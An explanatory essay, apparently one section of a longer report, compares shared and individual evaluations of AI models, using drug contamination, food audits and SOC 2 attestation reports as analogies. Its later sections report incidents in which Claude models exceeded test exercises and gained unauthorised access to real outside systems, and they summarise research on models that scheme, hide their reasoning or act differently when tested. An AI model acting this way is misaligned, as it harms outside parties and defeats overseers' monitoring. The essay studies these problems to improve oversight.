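Laboratories then began finding nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, at one manufacturer after another, which suggests that the cause was not simply carelessness at Huahai. By the end of January 2019, EDQM had suspended the valsartan certificates of seven companies in China, India and Mexico. The other companies mostly had far lower levels than Huahai. More than two months after disclosing the NDMA, Huahai reported a second nitrosamine, NDEA, in older batches. FDA then found NDMA in Huahai valsartan made by a process that did not use the suspect solvent, so the company's explanation of the cause was incomplete.

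Related medicines had the problem too. The FDA announced that Hetero Labs in India was recalling losartan because it contained another nitrosamine. In 2019 regulators found low levels of NDMA in batches of the diabetes medicine pioglitazone. Tests also found NDMA in the stomach medicine ranitidine, though the cause may be different, because ranitidine itself appears to break down into NDMA over time. The EU suspended the marketing authorisations of all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

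A group of EU regulators concluded that companies and authorities had failed to recognise the contamination risk during development, manufacture and evaluation, despite plenty of guidance on impurities. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *Tackling Serious Impurities* (2020) reports that the group also thought drug makers might not be overseeing the ingredient makers they hire closely enough. The group called for more effective audits, among many other changes.

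More audits of the same kind would almost certainly not have helped. Another ten auditors would have read the same records and found no NDMA results, because the whole industry had left it off the list of impurities to test for. A different kind of audit, in which the auditor asked to see every unexplained peak, might have done better. Inspectors did much better once they knew what to look for. When European inspectors returned in September 2018, they found that the site did not comply with good manufacturing practice for valsartan, according to EMA's *EU inspection finds Zhejiang Huahai site non-compliant for manufacture of valsartan*.

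Once somebody had found the gap, regulators could close it across the industry. FDA and several European laboratories published methods that any manufacturer could use to detect NDMA. In September 2019 EU authorities asked companies to check all human medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients for nitrosamines, and they later added biological medicines. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes three steps for companies: assess the risk of contamination, test the product if they identify a risk, and change the process or add controls if the test finds nitrosamines.

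Tracing the medicines that patients already had was harder. O'Donnell notes that Europe had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines, and companies could not easily say which batches of tablets contained which batches of ingredient. If a shared evaluation of an AI model missed a serious flaw, someone would similarly need to work out which deployers used the affected version, and for what.

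### The peanut supplier that Nestlé turned down

Separate audits are more useful when auditors already know how to find the flaw. In 2008 and 2009, products from the Peanut Corporation of America caused a salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill. Health officials linked nine deaths to it.

According to the usual account, which goes back to a congressional hearing in March 2009, Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the peanut company's plants years earlier and refused to buy from it because of poor hygiene. Kellogg did buy from the company, relying on a favourable audit by an outside firm that the peanut company had chosen and paid for.

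The comparison is imperfect because Nestlé's visits were in 2002 and 2006, well before the audit that Kellogg relied on, and one was to a different plant. The outside auditor may also have been more lenient because the supplier was paying, in which case sharing was not the main problem. But if the usual account is right, Kellogg could have learned a great deal by sending its own inspector. Food auditors knew that dirt and pests were dangerous and knew what to do when they saw them.

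An auditor could have rejected the peanut plants without a new laboratory method. That case was an evaluator's miss, a flaw that current methods can find but that one evaluator did not. The NDMA at Huahai was close to a method's blind spot, a flaw that nobody finds with the methods in normal use, however many evaluators there are. A second standard audit would have had the same gap as the first. The example is imperfect because the routine solvent test did leave a trace that someone could have followed up.

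The long-document flaw could be of either kind, depending on whether any evaluator already tests models on very long documents. The hospital often can't tell in advance, but it can ask the evaluator for any unexplained results, such as a summary that was shorter than expected.

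## How attestation reports are written, read and misread

Many technology companies already give their customers an attestation report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls and lists the tests that the company failed. A control is anything the company does to keep its service working as promised, such as removing a former employee's access or having a second engineer approve each change to the software. The company commissions and pays for the report, whereas in a pooled audit the customers pay.

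For technology providers, the usual attestation report is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and only certified public accountants can give the opinion. The reports are not public. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) explains that they are only for parties who know enough about the provider's system and services to understand them.

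### What is in the report

The provider's management writes a large part of a SOC 2 report. Management describes the service, the people and systems behind it, and the controls, and signs a short statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion, which comes first in the report, and a long table showing how they tested each control and what they found. Management can also add information at the end that the auditor does not check.

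The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity means that the system handles data completely, accurately and on time. It is the category closest to the long-document flaw, since a summary that omits the patient's allergy is incomplete. A customer who sees only the words "SOC 2" can't tell whether the auditor considered processing integrity.

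There are two types of report. As Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains, Type I covers whether the controls are suitably designed, while Type II also covers whether they operated effectively. A Type I report applies to a single date, and a Type II report to a period, typically between three months and a year. Suppose a provider requires a second engineer to approve every software change. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that this rule existed on, say, 30 June. For a Type II report, the auditor also looks for the approvals of some changes made during the period.

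The auditor usually tests a sample, so even an auditor with no blind spot can miss problems by chance. If 5% of changes had no approval and the auditor checks 25 changes at random, the chance of finding none of the unapproved ones is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

When a test shows that a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception. If the auditor thinks the provider met the criteria despite the exceptions, the overall opinion can still be favourable (accountants call this "unqualified"). If not, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, or an adverse one if the problems are widespread. A customer who reads only the opinion will therefore miss the smaller failures.

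Most providers depend on subcontractors, such as the company that hosts their data. The auditor can test the subcontractor's controls too, but more often the report leaves them out and lists what the subcontractor has to do for the provider's controls to be enough. The customer then needs the subcontractor's report as well, and that report may leave out further subcontractors.

Customers also have duties. For example, a provider can't stop a former nurse from logging in if the hospital doesn't report that the nurse has left. The report lists these duties as complementary user entity controls (CUECs), and the auditor's opinion assumes that customers carry them out. Financial and data-protection regulators expect customers to do so and to follow up on exceptions, according to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026). Forvis Mazars is an accounting firm that sells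 help with this, but the auditor's opinion does seem to hold only if customers carry out these controls.

### Reading an invented report

Larkfield, an invented company, sells hospitals a service that summarises patients' notes. It builds on a foundation model from another company. Its SOC 2 report runs to 80 pages, of which these are the important entries:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
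| Opinion | Unqualified, Type II, 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Categories | Security and confidentiality |
| Subcontractors left out | The cloud host and the developer of the foundation model |
| Customer's controls | The hospital closes the accounts of departing staff within one working day |
| Test of software changes | 2 of the 25 changes in the sample had no second approval, out of 400 changes in total |
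| Test of incident response | Not possible, because no incident occurred |
| Further information from management | Clinicians should check each summary against the notes |

The hospital's purchasing officer reads the report in early December 2026. The period it covers ended five months ago, so the officer asks Larkfield what has changed since. Providers often answer with a short letter, which is useful but contains only management's claims.

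Two failures in 25 is 8%, which would mean about 32 unapproved changes out of 400. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 100. The officer asks what the two changes were. If one of them altered the instructions Larkfield gives the model, it could have affected every summary.

The biggest security problem is the control left to the customer. The hospital's IT department closes accounts only once a week, so a former employee could read patients' notes for several days. Larkfield's auditor could not have found this, because it happens at the hospital. The officer has learned nothing about incident response except that Larkfield has a plan, which nobody has seen work.

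The report does not assess the quality of the summaries. Larkfield did not include the processing integrity category, and the report leaves out the model's developer. Even if Larkfield had included that category, the auditor would have tested only the controls that Larkfield described. If the control was to check that every uploaded file produced a summary, a summary with a missing allergy would have passed. The only hint about quality is management's advice at the end that clinicians should check each summary, which leaves the hospital to find any errors.

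The officer could still reasonably buy the service. The report is decent evidence that Larkfield protected its customers' data in the first half of 2026, so the hospital doesn't have to repeat that work. The hospital still needs to close accounts faster and try the service on its own long records.

### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, a group calling itself DeepDelver alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports contained test results that no auditor had produced.

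Delve is a start-up that sells software for preparing such reports. Clients use it to collect evidence, which an outside accounting firm then examines before signing the report. Two MIT students dropped out to start the company in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, one of the founders told the magazine in January 2026 that Delve had more than 1,000 customers.

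In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of these customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been open to the public. People at some of the affected companies pooled what they knew and analysed the files. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 575 files, made up of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for a different standard, ISO 27001.

A clumsy sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. On that basis, Corporate Compliance Insights and others reported that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. One shared sentence doesn't show that, because management can legitimately start from a template when describing ordinary controls, and many companies have the same ones. DeepDelver has somewhat better evidence, because another odd sentence appeared in 493 reports and an ungrammatical one in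 492. The group also says that clients supplied only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a chart of key roles.

The 259 Type II reports are more damaging, because the repeated text was in the auditor's part. They all stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported during the engagement", with the same word missing each time. One small company could easily go a few months without a reported incident, a significant change to key roles or a departing customer, but all 259 reports recorded none of these. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, independently of the others, the probability that none of them lost one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000.

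DeepDelver's most serious finding is that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the client had filled in its description or signed anything. An auditor can plan tests in advance but can't know the results.

The leaked files were drafts, and the signed reports may have differed. DeepDelver is anonymous, and its main author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when customers got false answers about its security. That gives the author a motive to put all the blame on Delve. But the group published the files, so anyone can repeat its searches.

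Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers in December that the claims were false and their reports valid, though he acknowledged that a document with links to drafts had been public by mistake. After DeepDelver's post, the company said it does not act as an auditor. "We have never signed an audit report," it wrote, according to Infinity Compliance, adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. Delve's statement may well be true, but DeepDelver's complaint is that Delve wrote the conclusions and the auditors merely signed them.

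Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company. The claims about Delve itself are still allegations, because neither the press coverage from that spring nor the guidance from the accountants' institute reports a finding against it by a court or regulator.

The institute did respond to the wider problem, without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an engagement does not meet professional standards if the auditor does not tailor it to the client's risks and so produces the same reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as for other clients. If the leaked drafts match what the auditors signed, it is difficult to see how those engagements could meet those standards.

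### Why so few recipients noticed

Comparing any two of these reports would have raised suspicion, but hardly anyone had two. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and a hospital that receives one from a supplier has no reason to compare it with one that a bank got from a different supplier. Each statement was also believable by itself. Experienced auditors, however, knew about the pattern. A month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those firms, so a buyer could have dismissed this as a sales pitch.

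Many recipients probably never read the report. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies ticked a box without looking at it. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Delve into compliance theatre* calls compliance regimes like this one "intentionally viral", because a company that must show it checks its suppliers will demand reports from them, and they will demand reports from theirs. This spreads good practice if people read the reports, but a purchasing department can meet its obligation just by filing them, and then it has little to gain from finding a problem.

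Some customers did look further, sending DeepDelver's company detailed questionnaires and asking for the report of a penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the system. The company had never had such a test, and lost several sales because it could not pass these reviews. So a customer could find serious problems at a single supplier without knowing about the leak, by asking for the evidence behind one claim.

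The accounting profession uses peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect its work, but this was badly suited to this problem. A firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, and in the meantime a buyer may mistake enrolment for a sign of quality. The AICPA also concedes that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal these risks. Where there are warning signs, it now suggests that reviewers compare about five engagements led by different partners. Its staff planned to contact reviewers early in the process, starting in June 2026.

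Auditors may have had reasons not to look closely. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns about arrangements in which a software vendor sends an auditor most of its clients, sets the deadline, or sells the examination as part of a package and fixes the fee. In such an arrangement, an auditor who finds many exceptions risks losing the vendor's other clients too.

Delve's case therefore differs from that of the contaminated valsartan, where the standard tests did not cover the dangerous chemical. Methods for checking a company's security controls already existed, but auditors allegedly did not use them. A customer can discover this by having someone competent repeat a few of the tests. The customer also has good reason to do so, since companies that rely on a flawed report may themselves be liable, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)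 points out.

### Two rules on when to rely on a report

European banks and US government agencies both have rules on how far they can rely on third-party checks, but the rules start from opposite assumptions.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, set out its approach in its *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019). A bank may use certifications and audit reports that the provider supplies, or it may join the provider's other customers in a pooled audit. Either way, the bank remains responsible. Before it uses the provider's certifications or reports, it should meet eight conditions:

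- It is satisfied with the audit plan.
- The scope covers the systems and key controls that the bank itself has identified, and the relevant legal requirements.
- It assesses the reports thoroughly and keeps checking that they are not out of date.
- Future reports will also cover the key systems and controls.
- It is satisfied that the auditor is competent, which can include repeating some of the auditor's checks on the evidence.
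- The auditor follows widely recognised standards and tests whether the key controls work in practice.
- The bank has a contractual right to ask for a wider scope, within reason.
- It keeps a contractual right to do its own audits when the function is critical or important.

A Type I report doesn't meet the sixth condition, because its auditor doesn't test whether the controls work. For critical or important functions, the bank should also not rely solely on certifications and the provider's reports over time. This limit doesn't apply to pooled audits, presumably because the customers organise them and can decide what the auditor examines.

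Since 17 January 2025, a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has covered banks' use of information technology services. These almost certainly include a foundation model that a bank uses over the internet. The detailed rules under that law contain much the same conditions and make the limit on relying solely on reports legally binding. In July 2025 the EBA proposed new guidelines for services other than information technology, to replace those from 2019.

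Before the US government set up FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, every agency that wanted a cloud service could end up repeating the same security assessment. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, an agency must presume that the assessment behind an existing FedRAMP authorisation is adequate for its own decision. An independent assessor normally examines the provider before authorisation, and the provider must keep reporting on its security afterwards.

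Despite the presumption, each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use and is still responsible for its own security. The head of an agency can ask for more if there is a "demonstrable need" for additional security requirements. A 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office also lets an agency set the presumption aside if the existing file is wholly or substantially deficient. In both cases the agency has to justify the extra work, whereas a European bank has to give reasons for doing less.

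In 2025 FedRAMP began to pilot FedRAMP 20x, a process that relies more on automated evidence and does not require an agency to sponsor the provider. This should reduce delays, but it also lets a service be authorised without any agency having examined it closely for its own use. Agencies that adopt the service later would then be relying on FedRAMP and the assessor alone.

The European rule would have been better at catching an empty SOC 2 report at a single supplier, because it requires the bank to look into the auditor and allows the bank to check the evidence. But it takes a lot of work, since hundreds of banks may each have to go through the same provider's report, and a small bank may do so badly. FedRAMP avoids that repeated work. Its staff also see many providers' files in one place, so they could notice that 259 files contained the same sentence with the same missing word.

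The European condition on scope seems the most useful for AI models. Like the Qualified Person's written assessment of a drug audit, it would show the hospital that nobody had tested the summaries. FedRAMP's presumption works best where agencies have similar needs, as they mostly do for encryption or account access, but their uses of AI models differ much more.

### Extending the format to AI

Developers of foundation models have SOC 2 reports too, and a deployer can easily read too much into them. An anonymous guide, State of AI (2026), lists OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 as covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. It also puts model safety and alignment entirely outside the scope of SOC 2. The guide is a weak source for the exact scope of OpenAI's report, but its general point follows from the SOC 2 criteria. A bank can learn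 from such a report how the developer protects the loan contracts the bank uploads, but not whether the model reads them correctly.

Accountants are now trying to cover more of this. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that AI evaluations will resemble SOC engagements in some respects, whatever they are called. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026), who works for the compliance software company Secureframe, calls the proposal the first substantive rewrite since the current criteria appeared in 2017. The draft adds criteria for testing resilience and disposing of data, and would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

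The draft deals with AI mainly in its "points of focus", which are examples of what to consider under each criterion. The AICPA took the same approach in 2022, updating the points of focus without changing the criteria (EY, 2022). Points of focus are not requirements, so two auditors could give the same model quite different amounts of attention. KPMG lists model reliability, bias and explainability among the AI risks that may matter in a SOC examination, but only where AI is relevant to the system and to what the provider has promised its customers. If Larkfield never promises that its summaries are complete, its auditor may have no reason to examine them.

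A more ambitious project pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, created the standard. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC present their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The words "first" and "independent" call for some caution, because the two organizations are selling the product and nobody has fully settled what independence should mean for an AI auditor. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) treats the combination as an aid for buyers choosing AI tools.

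AIUC-1 goes beyond SOC 2 because it includes tests of what the agent does. An outside tester tries to make it produce harmful or invented answers, misuse its tools, or follow an attacker's instructions. The standard also has requirements for privacy, security and accountability. This would be a clear improvement for Larkfield's customers, since someone would at least check the summaries for statements that the notes don't support. But a summary can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is accurate, and whether the tester would notice an omission from the middle of a very long record depends on the test cases.

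The result would apply to Larkfield's agent, with its particular instructions, tools and safeguards. It would also be some evidence about the underlying foundation model, because a model that constantly invented facts would probably fail inside any product. But a pass could be due to Larkfield's safeguards, so another company using the same model without them could not rely on the result. A pass also would not show whether the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test, which is closer to what METR and Apollo Research investigate.

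A buyer who receives one of these combined reports should look for the model's name and version, the date of the tests, and the kinds of input used, including the length of the longest document.

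## Depth of examination against the risk of joint failure

Two evaluators can test the same version of a model for the same uses and still deserve different amounts of trust. One may have spent three weeks sending questions to the finished model, while the other spent months inside the company, reading its logs and talking to its staff. Deployers who rely on the same specialist hope for the second kind of examination, and in exchange they accept that all of them will probably miss any flaw the specialist misses.

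### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits of AI developers by how much confidence they justify. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and needs to rely less on the developer's claims.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can find | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
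| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for its safety filters | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
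| 3 (high) | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

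At Level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, the auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. This check matters to a hospital that uses the model to summarise notes, because a Level 1 result could be about a slightly different model.

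In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at Level 1 and would be ready for Level 2 by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research, and might become possible during 2027 if that research was funded. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their support for more auditing is unsurprising, but they openly say what each level would miss.

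The costs are rough guesses, but they show why pooling is attractive. Twenty deployers who split a $1 million audit would pay $50,000 each, a sixth of the lowest estimated price of a Level 1 audit. Most deployers couldn't carry out even a Level 1 audit alone, because the developer would have to let them read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters.

Deeper examination doesn't remove every blind spot. An auditor at Level 3 could still miss a weakness that the whole industry shares, such as an unknown fault in the best techniques for training models to behave well. The failure to detect NDMA in valsartan was a gap of this kind. At Level 4, Brundage and colleagues call for several teams with "no shared dependencies", so even they wouldn't rely on one deep examination when the stakes are highest.

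### What an embedded evaluator can see

A deployer normally gets a finished model with its safeguards on, and can send it questions and read the answers. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI's embedded assessors can also get access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. Mowshowitz, who quotes this list from OpenAI's announcement, thinks it is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access agreed for it.

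Some behaviour shows up only when an evaluator can change the model's setup. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a test exercise. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A bank that uses a model with safeguards on might never see this behaviour, but it would still want to know about it because safeguards sometimes fail.

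Classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Customers had little chance of finding the gap, since the company's own staff took that long to notice it.

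Evaluators can also ask for old records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. The files they gathered contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR apparently contributed to the discovery mainly by requesting the files, which no deployer could have done.

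A specialist can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. No ordinary deployer could have gained access to all four companies.

This work takes scarce people and a lot of computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators as under pressure from the pace of development and soaring computing costs, just as models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. A thousand deployers can't realistically each have a separate embedded team, and even a shared team may fall short. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when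 making decisions.

### Why testing the finished model can be too late

Apollo Research gives three reasons to examine a model before it is finished. First, a model can do harm inside the company before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which evaluators can't learn by questioning the model. Third, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them, so a deceptive model could look harmless until customers start using it. For this last reason, Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

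Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass the final tests only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations.

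Both might be true at the end of training without having been true throughout. A checkpoint from the middle of training might reason openly about how to get a high score while keeping its own goals. Further training could then teach the model to conceal this plan, or could change its reasoning so that the plan no longer appears in writing. An evaluator who tests only the finished model would miss what a test of the earlier checkpoint might have caught.

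The evaluator could also examine the training data, to see whether training rewarded the behaviour, and a log of how the developer responded to problems. Apollo's case for the log is quite persuasive. If engineers notice alarming reasoning, they might train the model on examples with nicer reasoning, which could be a sensible repair. But if they repeat it whenever alarming reasoning appears, they may end up with a model that writes innocent reasoning and behaves as badly as before. The final model and its reasoning would both look fine, and only the log would show how many rounds of repair had produced them.

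How often this happens is unknown. Apollo Research thinks scheming is easier to detect during training but is "very uncertain" about this. It also admits that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear which tests would find it. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself and has an interest in developers wanting them. Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during training. Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. This shows that a tendency can grow during training, but not that it becomes harder to detect, as Apollo's argument requires.

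Even so, the cost of looking may be modest. Final tests delay a release, whereas an evaluator can study checkpoints while training continues.

In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that developers need to be confident in all four to continue safely. A deployer could check part of the second claim and almost nothing of the others.

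None of this applies to the long-document flaw, which anyone with a long enough record can find in the finished model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says that testing before sale suits cars and toys because their main danger is to the consumer. It argues that AI can be dangerous earlier than that, but a hospital that buys a model is still a consumer.

### How withheld evidence changed METR's view

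METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much difference access can make, even when it is limited to a single document. The review covers the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) where the company argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

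For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report but did not have the wider access that Anthropic later promised its evaluators. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or on how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

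The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hospital's security team could have studied every page of the public report and still trusted the monitoring too much. Twenty such teams would have made the same mistake, because they would all have read the same report.

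METR's agreement that the risk is low rests on models not yet being able to do enough damage, so each more capable model weakens it. An agreement based on good safeguards might have carried over to the next model.

A review of this kind can also improve the public report. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's previous risk report, published an updated review in May, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Those changes would reach every reader, including deployers who had never heard of METR.

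For its November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access but could show less of what it found. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outside readers can't judge which conclusion would be right.

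An assessor examines private facts and publishes a conclusion without them, which protects the company's secrets but leaves the reader to trust the assessor. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism. Deep access doesn't always have this effect. In METR's study of the four developers last spring, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. How much a company may redact depends on the publication terms.

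### A model with 100 flaws

Evaluators who examine a model in depth clearly find some things that deployers can't, but a few deployers who talk to each other can also find a good deal. A hypothetical example helps compare the two approaches.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws. A light evaluation, the kind a deployer can do for itself, can find 55 of them. Finding another 30 takes deep access, and current methods can't find the last 15. Twenty deployers use the model, and each one's light evaluation has a 0.3 chance of finding each of those 55 flaws. They could instead jointly pay for one deep evaluation, which has a 0.8 chance of finding each of the 85 flaws that current methods can find.

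A deployer working alone finds 55 × 0.3 = 16.5 flaws on average and misses 83.5.

If the twenty share their findings, a flaw within reach goes undetected only if all of them miss it. The chance of that is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Together they find nearly all of the 55 flaws within reach and miss the other 45.

The pooled evaluation finds 85 × 0.8 = 68 flaws, so it misses 32. If the deployers also do their light evaluations and share the results, they find almost everything within their reach that the specialist overlooked. The combined evaluations still miss 30 × 0.2 = 6 of the flaws that need deep access and the 15 that nobody can find, for a total of 21.

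Now suppose that none of the 85 flaws needs deep access, so everyone could find any of them. The pooled evaluation does no better than before, but the twenty together now miss only the 15 flaws that current methods can't find and, on average, much less than one other.

| Arrangement | Expected misses if 30 flaws need deep access | Expected misses if none do |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer alone | 83.5 | 74.5 |
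| Twenty deployers who share findings | 45 | 15 |
| One pooled deep evaluation | 32 | 32 |
| The pooled evaluation plus shared light ones | 21 | 15 |

With these probabilities, the pooled evaluation beats the twenty sharing deployers if more than 17 of the 85 findable flaws need deep access. If fewer than 17 do, the deployers would do better to share their own findings than to pay for the pooled evaluation. If no flaw needs deep access, five deployers who share their findings are enough to beat the specialist, missing about 29 flaws to the specialist's 32.

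Sharing accounts for most of the improvement. In the first version, it cuts a deployer's misses from 83.5 to 45 without anyone getting new access to the model. Replacing the shared light evaluations with the deep one removes only 13 more. Drug makers who keep their audit reports to themselves miss the easier of the two gains.

Pooling doesn't always increase joint failures, either. If 30 flaws need deep access, all twenty deployers would miss the same 45 flaws on their own, and the pooled evaluation cuts that number to 32. The fear that one evaluation will leave everyone exposed to the same flaws fits the second version better, where pooling raises the number missed by everyone from 15 to 32.

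These figures, like the earlier sum for three deployers, assume that separate evaluations err independently. If all twenty deployers ran identical tests and got identical results, together they would find 16.5 flaws, the same number as one deployer alone.

Sharing also helps less if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each light evaluation has a 0.55 chance of finding each flaw in one half of the 55 within reach, and only a 0.05 chance for each flaw in the other half. The average is still 0.3, so a lone deployer misses 83.5 flaws, as before. But each hard flaw now has about a 36% chance of getting past all twenty evaluations, so the group misses about 55 flaws instead of 45. Real evaluators' errors probably overlap too, so the figures for sharing are somewhat optimistic.

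The example also counts every flaw equally. A hospital might reasonably care more about one missing allergy than about several of the flaws that Apollo looks for, and a government might take the opposite view. Nobody outside the company can say how many of a real model's flaws need deep access to find. That uncertainty is a decent argument for doing both kinds of evaluation, since the combination is best or tied for best in both versions of the example.

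### When failing together is worse

A flaw that twenty deployers miss together isn't necessarily worse than one they each miss separately. If a model drops an allergy from one summary in 10,000, twenty hospitals of the same size will harm about twenty times as many patients as one, whoever evaluated the model. The developer can also repair a shared model once, whereas twenty unrelated flaws might need twenty repairs.

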